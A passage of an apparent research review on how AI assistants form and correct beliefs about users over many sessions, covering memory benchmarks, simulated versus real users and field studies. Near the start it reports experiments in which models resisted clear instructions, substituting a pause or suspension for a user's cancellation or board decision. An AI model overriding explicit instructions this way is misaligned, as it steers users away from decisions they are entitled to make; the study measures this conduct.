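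When Yang retested five models without the preceding conversation, they wrote the Alex message all 130 times, so they don't generally refuse to write it. But the conversation wasn't the only influence on Kimi and GLM. They mostly resisted bringing Alex back and usually agreed to rule it out, even when that reversed the earlier conversation.

In 36 of the 90 board e-mails, the model replaced the decision with a pause or delay. Yang tested how such a change and other kinds of resistance affect what people do next. In the experiment, 360 participants asked an assistant with scripted replies to write a letter cancelling an investment. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter suspending the investment instead. Forty-five of them sent that letter and seven sent a proper cancellation, while 53 of the 60 people in a group that got the right letter from the start sent a cancellation. Eleven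 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the group given the suspension letter felt hardly more questioned by the assistant than the group given the right one.

All of this history fit into one long conversation, so the study doesn't show that stored memories have the same effect months later. The simulated users also gave no reason for changing their minds, and some people would welcome a question before reversing a major decision. Still, the results show that an assistant doesn't always follow a clear instruction when it conflicts with the assistant's idea of what its user wants.

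### What can break the loop

One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* said that explicit corrections could help. For Nora's corrections to work, she must notice the problem, and the assistant must give her words enough weight.

Suppose she finally says, "Show me supplier e-mails before you send them," and the assistant assumes that someone who wants to review them is 1,000 times more likely to say this than someone who doesn't. After 10 silent sessions, her request would change the odds from 519 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference to about 2 to 1 against it. After 20, the odds would still be 30 to 1 in favour. A correction reliably breaks the loop only if it replaces the inferences from silence instead of adding to them.

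The assistant must also record the user's correction in its stored note. Chen and colleagues included histories in which the user accepted an arrangement and explicitly changed it in a later session. Models given the full conversation acted appropriately in 73.6% of these cases. Models using one of the four memory systems did so less often, from 39.5% with Mem0 to 59.1% with LangMem.

Mao and colleagues compared ways of correcting a false claim that MiniMax-M3, running in the Hermes framework, had saved in its notes. Without any correction, 36.3% of answers to follow-up questions on the same subject relied on the claim. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered this to 33.6%, and asking the agent to edit or delete its note lowered it to 30.3%. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified worked best, at 27.8%, but could also make it doubt correct notes. Two rounds of editing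 reduced reliance to about the level of runs that had never saved the claim, yet about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes, where they may lead to the same mistake again.

Another remedy is for the assistant to ask occasionally even when it calculates that it shouldn't. Harrison and colleagues show that a similar remedy works for the seller. If the seller avoids prices at which both demand curves predict the same result, it finds the true curve quickly, and its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long it goes on selling. Nora's assistant could do the same by showing her a draft from time to time, since her reaction to it would depend on what she wants.

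Such checks have a downside when the belief is right. After ten silent sessions, asking a question has a value of 1.0 if silence means nothing and 0.02 if it means what the assistant assumes. With a penalty of 0.15 for asking, the question is worthwhile if there is at least a 13% chance that silence means nothing.

Random questions can also miss the mistaken belief. If an assistant asks about one of 28 preferences, chosen at random, every ten sessions, it has only about a 30% chance of asking about a particular misreading within 100 sessions. It would do better to concentrate on beliefs that rest on a single remark or lead to actions with serious consequences. If it asks "Shall I send it as usual?", Nora may say yes only to that one e-mail, and the assistant might count her answer as further support for its rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies a related form of confirmation bias in the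 evidence that language models choose to test.

Chen and colleagues developed a remedy that doesn't depend on how confident the assistant is. Their Grounding Layer keeps a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, along with the supporting dialogue. Software checks this record before any action with real consequences, and if the user never agreed, the assistant has to ask first. With LangMem, this reduced unauthorized actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek-Flash. However, Qwen handled both the accepted and the ignored version of a proposal correctly in only 51% of cases, and DeepSeek in only 36%. In Nora's case, the record would help only if the assistant had correctly understood that "Just send it" applied to one e-mail.

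## Why do the usual scores miss a lasting misreading, and which tests detect it?

Suppose Nora's assistant still e-mails her suppliers without showing her the messages first but gets everything else right. An evaluator who tests ten of her preferences after every session would record 90% after sessions 5, 10 and 20. On a learning curve, the assistant would appear to have learned almost everything it could.

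Another assistant could produce the same curve by making one random error per session. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to track each preference separately and calculate how often an error in one session recurs in the next. This rate is 100% for Nora's assistant but 10% for the other, whose errors are equally likely to affect any of the ten preferences. Most live tests already collect the data for this calculation.

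An evaluator who compares only average scores can miss the problem even with a no-memory condition. Suppose that without memory the assistant gets five of the ten preferences right, including the one about e-mails, which it gets right because it shows drafts by default. Memory then raises its score from 50% to 90%, but the average doesn't show that the assistant now gets the e-mail preference wrong.

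Correction counts can be even more misleading. Imagine that the wrong belief leads to 100 unwanted e-mails a month across many users, that the assistants fail to store any of the corrections, and that users gradually give up:

| Month | Unwanted e-mails | Chance that the user objects | Corrections logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

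Corrections fall by 87.5% while the error stays the same. The log contains only the number of errors multiplied by the chance that a user objects to one, so the evaluator needs a separate estimate of that chance, which planting known mistakes can provide. If users object to 3 of 30 planted mistakes in month 4, the chance is about 10%, and 10 logged corrections suggest 100 errors. But 3 out of 30 is also compatible with a chance anywhere from 2% to 27%, or between about 40 and 480 errors, so a useful estimate requires many more planted mistakes.

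### Benchmarks that leave out wrong beliefs

Some benchmarks can't contain a misreading. In ActiveWebPref, Wang and colleagues define the assistant's profile as a subset of the user's true profile, so it can have gaps but no errors. Their questioning method skips any preference for which the profile already has a value. This is sensible in a benchmark where asking again can't reveal anything new, but in real use it would keep the assistant from ever asking about a preference it had misread.

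ATRBench, by Wu and colleagues, also treats ignorance as the only problem. By design, the assistant either learns a rule correctly or doesn't learn it. False information can still get in when the software overlooks a match, and an assistant might infer a false rule on its own, but the results would show both cases as missing knowledge. The benchmark also couldn't show an assistant correcting such an error, because the user is offline during the tests.

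An assistant in MultiSessionCollab can misread its user, but the simulated user is built to object every time. That corresponds to a chance of objecting close to 1 in every month of the table above, so corrections track errors well and no misreading can go unnoticed. Mehri and colleagues left coding tasks out of the benchmark because even this simulated user behaved unreliably in them. They list preferences that change over time, or that users show only through their behaviour, as possible extensions.

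Because MemPABench has live sessions and changing preferences, an assistant's beliefs about the user can be wrong from the start or become outdated. But the benchmark's main probes come after the last session, so they can't show how long an error has lasted.

### Putting the old preference among the answers

A wrong answer is more informative if the evaluator can tell which belief produced it. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench (revised November 2026) around this idea. When a user's preference has changed, one of the five possible replies fits the old preference.

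The benchmark has 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history averaging about 163,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated a third of the users. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what they now prefer, although they may express the new preference in later conversations.

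One of the users is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she likes to be consoled with stories and imagery. By late November, after a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". One of the five replies describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, which fits her old preference. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. The other three use styles she has never asked for.

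Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. If a model's errors on changed preferences were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would match the old preference. The share was higher than that for all 25 models, averaging 29.2% (95% interval 26.9% to 31.4%). All 25 also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average.

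These effects are small, and most of the wrong answers have some other cause. The models got about three quarters of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so an excess of 4.2 points among the errors means they chose the old preference about three extra times per 100 questions.

The excess also depends heavily on which model wrote the questions. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions generated with o3, but 25.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% with Gemini 3 Flash. The o3 questions make up less than a quarter of the benchmark, and without them there would be hardly any excess. The difference between changed and unchanged preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three generators, so it is better evidence that models have trouble updating.

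Li and colleagues filtered their questions in a way that makes the scores harder to interpret. They kept only the 9.4% of 45,006 candidates that five models all got wrong without the full history. This removes questions that a model could answer from the immediate context, but it also favours questions in which the context points to a wrong reply. Ten of the 25 models scored below chance, and GPT-5 got only 15.4% right even when the preference had never changed. In a version that required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy was 38.9% and the old preference made up 54.3% of errors. The strict filter may therefore understate models' tendency to choose the old preference. In either version, accuracy is a poor guide to how often an assistant would follow an outdated preference in everyday use.

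### When models have all the evidence

Li and colleagues gave two newer models 200 of the questions with different amounts of information:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
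| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

The sentence stating the change added 22 and 11 points, but only 20.5 and 5.5 compared with the full history.

Li and colleagues also tried an irrelevant sentence, about clearing out an e-mail inbox, on 195 of the questions. It made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so up to half of Gemini's gain may have nothing to do with learning about the change. GPT-6 Astra's gain looks real, since a paraphrase that never named the new preference still added 16.9 points. But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time after the user had said outright what they wanted. Some of these errors may come from unclear replies. When asked which preference a single reply fitted, the two models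 agreed with the benchmark about 82% of the time.

Both models scored lowest when they used their own notes. Li and colleagues had told them to record any preference that changed and why, but Gemini 4 Argon still scored 16 points lower with its notes than when it read the conversations.

As in MemPABench, searching the history is difficult because the relevant conversation rarely resembles the question. A standard keyword search found the conversation containing the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with an expected 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences dropped from 52.1% to 42.2% when it was given ten messages chosen by this search instead of the full history.

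### How often people's preferences change

Li and colleagues based the 15% chance of a change on their study of 160 people, in which large shifts followed 17.5% of 470 events (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). They counted a shift as large if a rating moved by at least three points. The share would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

People also rate the same thing differently from one week to the next for no particular reason, and the 17.5% includes this ordinary variation. The dataset includes events that people planned but then delayed or cancelled. Comparing those with the events that took place would better show what the events themselves changed. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

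HorizonBench can identify an outdated belief at one moment, but it can't show whether a model would keep that belief after the user reacted.

### Memories that events have made invalid

A related test, *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), covers facts and routines as well as preferences. It has 400 scenarios in which a later remark by the user invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the assistant has to work out a consequence, such as not planning a bike commute for now because a user who cycles to work has broken a leg.

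Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds. The second takes it for granted, for instance by requesting a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that the assistant can handle well only if it has updated its belief. These are the shares of correct responses, averaged over both kinds of scenario:

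| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

All these models date from early 2026 or before. The differences between columns matter more than the exact scores. An evaluator who asked only the direct question would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detects when its information is out of date, but would miss that the model still often acts on that information in use.

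The second question is realistic even though people seldom state false premises about themselves, because an assistant can supply one itself. If it has wrongly noted that Nora wants e-mails sent without review, it may plan every task on that assumption.

Chao and colleagues examined the failures of the memory system LightMem in more detail. On the false-premise questions, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When the new evidence first arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. The old and new information then both stayed in memory, and on these questions the old entry usually came first in the search results.

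CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, compares each new session with existing memories before saving it. It can keep an old entry, replace it, mark it as outdated, or record that the current state is unknown. The last option replaces a wrong belief with an acknowledged gap that an assistant could ask about. CUPMem did much better than the other systems on the first two questions but scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

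Some scenarios call for bold inferences. In one, a user finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the assistant should conclude that they no longer live in Portland, though they might be travelling. Human experts reviewed every scenario, and the automatic judge agreed with people on 95.8% of responses, but a cautious assistant might reasonably ask before changing such a belief.

### What happens without the memory?

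HorizonBench and STALE need an answer key. Another approach is to remove a memory and see whether the assistant does better. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn by writing text files. One had noted that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters erased every mention of this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

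Erasing a memory is informative only if the assistant would otherwise have used it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product:

effect of storing a memory = chance that the search returns it × its effect when returned

If the search never returns a memory, the first factor is zero, so deleting the memory changes nothing. The experiment gives the same result for a useless memory and for a vital one that the assistant never saw. Behnam and Wang found that the search never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, a test of long chat histories, and 67% of those in LoCoMo.

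They reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random. With two places, 90 trials and 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times, whatever the search would have returned, so the evaluator can compare the answers with and without it. With this method, the score for distinguishing needed from unneeded memories rose from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is modest, and a memory's measured usefulness for past questions didn't predict its usefulness for new ones.

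Behnam and Wang tested factual memories, not beliefs about what users want, but their argument applies to both. If Nora's complaint is stored but the search never retrieves it, it can't correct anything. The wrong note about her e-mails, by contrast, is in every prompt, so nobody sees what would happen without it. Hiding the note in a random tenth of sessions would provide that comparison.

The evaluator would have to choose the outcome carefully. With the note, the assistant sends the e-mails and Nora says nothing. Without it, the assistant shows her a draft and she changes two sentences. If the evaluator counted corrections, the assistant would score better with the mistaken note, even though Nora's edits are the evidence that she wants to see the drafts.

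### Planting a wrong belief

The most direct test would give an assistant a wrong belief about its user and count the sessions until it corrects the belief. Nobody appears to have published such a test for user preferences. Several experiments come close:

- *StateWise* (2026) starts agents with corrupted memory about their work and follows them through 32 sequences of four tasks. Without repair, they completed 0% of the first tasks and 1% of the later ones correctly and safely. With the paper's repair method, they completed 90.6% and 92.7%, about as many as agents whose memory was correct from the start.
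- *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) plants a wrong answer, lets the system save it again six times and then adds a correction. In one case, a user had taken 17 days of social media breaks and the planted answer was 12. The system still answered 12.
- *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) feeds simulated agents a false statement. Those that trusted the source stayed wrong for the whole simulated week and acted on the falsehood more than 800 times per run.

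These experiments concern facts, which an agent can often check for itself, but an assistant can't look up whether Nora wants to see her e-mails. The assistant has to rely on what she says and does, so a test for preferences has to vary how she reacts.

The evaluator could run the same series of sessions with three starting memories and two kinds of simulated user:

| Starting memory | User who complains | User who never complains |
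|---|---|---|
| Wrong preference | Do complaints repair the belief? | Does the assistant check the belief unprompted? |
| No information | How quickly does it learn? | Does it ask? |
| Correct preference | Does it keep the belief? | Does it ask unnecessarily? |

The second row shows how much worse a wrong belief is than having no belief. The third row is a safeguard, because an assistant that regularly discarded all its beliefs would correct wrong ones quickly but be tiresome to use.

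A test of the user who never complains could use parts of existing benchmarks. In MemPABench's probes, Li and colleagues tell the simulated user to correct wrong facts and invented steps but to give "no praise, complaint, or hint" about the form of the answer. Because that user never states a preference, the test would also need something like ATRBench's software to answer direct questions truthfully. If the user gives no other clue, the assistant can find out that it is wrong only by asking.

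The planted belief must affect what the assistant does. In *Belief Memory*, the experimenters selected flawed memories that contradicted the best action and ranked high in the search results. For Nora's assistant, a probe before session 1 could confirm that it would send the e-mail without Nora seeing it. The evaluator could write the false note directly into memory, which gives every assistant the same starting point. Alternatively, the evaluator could let each assistant draw the wrong conclusion from a remark like "Just send it". This is more realistic, but some assistants won't make the mistake.

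The user's complaints should come in a later session than the one that plants the belief, because correcting it in the same session would make the test too easy. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that the memory systems Mem0 and LangMem recorded a colleague's promotion to administrator as a current fact unless its reversal came up in the same session.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a repair. A false claim may disappear from memory without the agent having corrected it, as *KEEPER* notes about the metal pot. A stricter test would require the right behaviour in, say, three consecutive probes. The stored notes need a separate check, because Mao and colleagues found that false claims can stay there after behaviour has nearly returned to normal.

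An assistant that learns only from complaints can learn no faster than the user complains. If the preference comes up once per session and the user objects with probability 0.8, the first complaint comes after 1.25 sessions on average, compared with 10 sessions if the probability is 0.1. An assistant that takes much longer than the average wait to correct the misreading isn't learning from the complaints it gets.

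The results need to include runs in which the assistant never corrects its wrong belief. Suppose the assistant corrects the belief after two sessions in four of ten runs, and is still wrong in the other six when the test ends after 20 sessions. The average time to repair is two sessions among the successful runs, but across all ten runs the assistant spends an average of 12.8 sessions acting on the wrong belief. Plotting the share of runs still wrong after each session would show both the early repairs and the lasting errors.

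The test would need many runs to measure a low correction rate. Even if all 20 assistants tested kept the wrong belief to the end, the true share that would correct it in that time could be as high as 14%.

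## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

An evaluator can make a simulated user complain every time or never. Real people do something in between, and they also get bored, misremember things and change their minds. Since most of the multi-session results so far come from simulated users, it matters how well these imitate people. Five kinds of behaviour are especially important for tests of learning:

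| What people do | What happens to the test if the simulated user does it badly |
|---|---|
| Answer questions truthfully, most of the time | Perfect answers make questions look too valuable, and careless ones make them look useless |
| Reveal preferences indirectly | A user who volunteers everything leaves nothing to infer or ask about |
| Get tired of questions | Endless patience favours an assistant that asks too much |
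| Give up on corrections | A user who always objects gives the assistant too many chances to repair a misreading |
| Change their minds | With fixed preferences, a correct belief never goes out of date |

Benchmarks often set these behaviours with fixed rules. ATRBench's software is designed to answer truthfully, and the simulated user in MultiSessionCollab keeps objecting. Such rules make a test repeatable, but they may not match how any real person behaves. A language model can choose the behaviour instead, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that prompted simulators struggle to stick to their assigned goals or profiles. If a simulated Nora forgets halfway through a session that she wants short answers, the evaluator's answer key is wrong for the rest of the session.

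### Simulated customers are easier to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Three people did each task, all with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

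Zhou and colleagues summarize the resemblance in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour: style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. One compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and one compares the ratings they give. For each feature of behaviour, the similarity is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

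where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48.

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Except within the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.4. The general-purpose models in the main results all date from 2025 or earlier.

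The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers tended to supply all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When something went wrong, people might write "This is ridiculous", while simulators more often politely tried another approach. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and document writing, also found prompted simulators too wordy and too polite.

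Both habits would distort a test of learning. If the user volunteers every detail, the assistant gains little by asking questions, so the test understates their value. If the user rarely pushes back, the assistant receives few corrections, and its misreadings look rarer than they are. MultiSessionCollab's user errs in the opposite direction, so no single adjustment would fix all the benchmarks.

Simulated users also tended to rate the agent too highly. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score was too high by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done. Overestimating by the same amount in every session wouldn't change the slope of a learning curve, but if the score is already 4.5 out of 5 in session 1, it has little room to rise.

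Replacing the judge with a program doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. Of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, participants rated 70.6% as successes, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as failures or only partial successes. Known errors in the benchmark may account for some of this disagreement.

Making a simulator more realistic takes more than better instructions. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on how people had behaved. Some features moved closer to the human rates, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

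The participants were playing roles, which limits how natural their behaviour was. The behavioural scores also compare averages. A simulator could match people's average politeness by making every customer equally polite, but that simulator would be useless for testing whether an assistant can tell one customer from another.

### Predicting what one person prefers

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real users person by person. In 2023, 1,500 people had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated responses from various models. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second was trained on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the third was also adapted to the individual's own ratings. The fourth had a description of the person in its prompt.

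Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. They counted how often its favourite among the four models was also the person's:

| Prediction based on | Same favourite |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own numerical ratings | 68.8% |

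The last row is a measure of how consistent people are, since it compares their ratings with their ranking of the same four conversations.

The simulated users matched people's average preferences much better than individual ones. Their overall preferences among the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with people's, although a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which of several assistants people generally prefer, if the differences are large. They are much less able to stand in for a particular person, which a test of personalization requires.

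The human results also suggest that the personal part of a gain can be small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually adapted model 5.8 points above the unmodified one, and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above it, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require knowing the individual. The model with a personal description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the unmodified one, largely because its responses were shorter.

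### What an assistant learns from a simulated user

An unrealistic simulator does more damage when developers use it for training as well as testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model, trained further on messages people had written to chatbots.

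In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each of at least five turns:

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
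| Trained with the simulator based on human messages, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

After training with the role-playing model, the assistant's score from automatic judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that same model played the user. But people working on writing tasks noticed no overall improvement.

A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help, but a larger simulator trained on human messages did. A difference in tasks may explain why UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on human messages, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers had to follow detailed instructions, which they think the specialized simulators did poorly. A simulated user in a test of personalization needs both abilities, because it should write like a person and still keep to a set of hidden preferences for months.

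### Very little validation covers several sessions

These comparisons cover single conversations, or a few unrelated ones in one sitting. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing whether their conclusions hold over longer interactions. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates users with networks of psychological traits, says its approach still needs to be checked against data from people over time.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a check across sessions. Five volunteers chatted with fictional characters for about 1,000 turns each and rated their satisfaction after every turn. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator on each person's messages and tested it on complete sessions left out of training. A judge model compared the person's real next message with the simulated one and picked the simulated one as real 56% of the time, where 50% would mean it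 couldn't tell them apart. When the simulated message came from a language model given a written profile of the person, the judge picked it only 24% of the time.

The simulators also learned when to leave a conversation, a kind of tiring that most benchmarks don't simulate. The comparison above doesn't test this, because it covers only individual messages. A simulated Nora could pass it and still complain about the tenth unwanted e-mail as readily as about the first.

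To check that, an evaluator would need to record how often real people object to the same mistake the first, second and fifth time it happens, and see whether the simulator's objections decline at the same rate. None of these studies reports this comparison.

### Five days with three kinds of chatbot

Studies that follow real people avoid the simulation problem, but they need a comparison group, as Akbulut and colleagues show in an experiment on relationship advice. All participants first completed a survey about their personality, habits and life events, which took a median of 26 minutes. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. One had no personal information, one received the same summary of the person's survey answers every day, and one received a growing summary of the earlier conversations. The daily conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes, each on a set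 topic such as personal boundaries.

The table shows how much several measures rose per session without personalization, and how much faster they rose with it:

| Measure | Rise without personalization | Extra with survey profile | Extra with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
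| Personal details shared, counted in the messages | 0.16 | not reported | 0.10 |

Only two of the extra rises were statistically significant: advice with the survey profile (p = 0.046) and shared details with memory (p = 0.011). Neither p-value is corrected for the study's many comparisons.

The chatbot with the survey profile had the same information about its users on day 5 as on day 1, yet people found it more useful each day. This rise probably reflects people getting used to the chatbot or to the task, but an evaluator who saw only that group's results might take it as evidence that the chatbot was learning about its users.

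After the first session, the memory group was already 0.34 points less willing to take advice than the group without personalization, although the chatbot had no memories yet. It did have instructions to personalize its replies, which may explain the difference. An evaluator who compares assistants with and without memory should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same, or Δ(1) won't be zero.

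The results don't rule out a benefit from memory. Usefulness rose 0.04 points more per session with memory than without, but the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.11. At the upper end, usefulness would have risen nearly twice as fast with memory as without.

People shared more details with the chatbot that remembered, which suggests an effect that simulated users with a fixed list of facts can't reproduce. If memory leads people to share more, it can improve the user model by adding new information as well as by keeping what they already shared. However, Akbulut and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbot's summaries were accurate, so the study can't show whether the user model improved.

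### Two weeks with an emotional-support companion

One deployment measured both accuracy and people's impressions. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion called PAIR for 14 days. Their other paper, *PAIR* (2026), describes the same deployment, with the same participants, the same 1,093 sessions and many of the same quotations, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

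In each session, the participant described an event and rated how pleasant, activated and in control they felt, each from 1 to 9. The companion, running on Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the same three ratings. Participants entered their ratings before seeing any interpretation, so the companion couldn't influence those ratings. Every evening, a smaller model updated a memory of up to 150 words, which included past estimation errors and recent corrections.

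After two weeks, participants rated the companion an average of 5.37 out of 7 for coming to understand them over time. Its estimates of how pleasant they felt were off by 1.2 points on average, and this error showed no statistically significant decline (p = 0.087 after correction for multiple tests).

The companion may still have learned something about its users. The estimated trend in its error is a fall of roughly 0.2 points over the two weeks, with an interval from a fall of about 0.4 points to practically no change. Participants' descriptions also got shorter by 3.4% a day, or more than a third by the end, so the companion may have needed better knowledge of its users just to keep its error steady with less text.

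The participants were also learning how to interact with the companion, which could have reduced the error even if memory didn't help. One began to state feelings explicitly because the companion had underestimated them. Another couldn't tell whether the model had improved or "I interacted with it better". The study had no comparison group using a companion without memory, so it can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of participants' learning.

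Participants' ratings of how well the companion understood them were almost uncorrelated with the error in its numerical estimates, with correlations of −0.01 for pleasantness, 0.03 for activation and 0.10 for control. Participants never saw the estimates and were judging the conversation, in which they valued follow-up questions and acknowledgment of their feelings. Also, 96% of the understanding ratings were 5 or higher, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. The companion might have learned about someone's job, pets and routines without its estimates getting more accurate. Even so, a high rating for understanding is clearly poor evidence that an assistant's estimates are accurate.

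The interviews include examples of both forgetting and lasting misreadings. Nine of the 19 participants described corrections that didn't persist or said they had eventually stopped correcting the companion, while six said it had incorporated their feedback. One participant found that it "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and treated occasional activities as habits.

The memory's design may explain both problems. Quan and colleagues report that the profile from the first interview stayed available throughout, but the memory held only the two most recent corrections and one-line summaries of the previous four days. A third correction could therefore push out the first.

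The correction log shows little sign of these problems. Participants wrote a correction in just 4.0% of sessions, and the companion asked for one only when a participant rated its understanding at 4 or below. Eight of the corrections concerned memory, although 12 of the 19 participants said in interviews that the companion had forgotten earlier context.

### Who takes part, and who stays

A study of 19 people can show that a problem exists but will easily miss a rare one. If the assistant had a particular lasting misreading of 5% of users, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 19 participants were affected, however many sessions each completed. The participants were between 18 and 33 years old and mostly familiar with AI. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

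Dropout can make an assistant appear to improve. Suppose 80 users rate an assistant 6 out of 7 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 5.2. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 6 even though no one's rating changed. In *Tailored to you*, 108 of the 1,107 people who started the first session didn't finish all five, and in the PAIR deployment 5 of 24 withdrew. Both teams analysed only people who finished, so a changing mix of users can't explain their trends. But their results cover only people who stayed, and users whom an assistant misreads badly may be among the first to leave.

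Both studies paid their participants, which probably kept dropout down. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) reports that some participants dropped out early even in a five-day pilot on their own phones. Participants in that pilot described the assistant as increasingly personalized.

Two weeks may also be too short to separate the assistant's learning from the effect of novelty on users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that studies need at least four weeks to detect changes that don't follow a straight line, such as an early rise followed by a decline.

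### What could serve as the true answer for a real person?

In a study with real people, evaluators have no list of correct preferences to score the assistant against unless they supply one. Mehri and colleagues did this in their 19-person study by assigning preferences to participants, but someone who adopts a preference for an hour may mind less when the assistant ignores it than someone who actually holds it.

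One alternative is to ask the same person more than once. Suppose someone judges the same pairs of answers twice, a few days apart, and each judgment reflects their real preference with probability a, independently of the other. The two judgments then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

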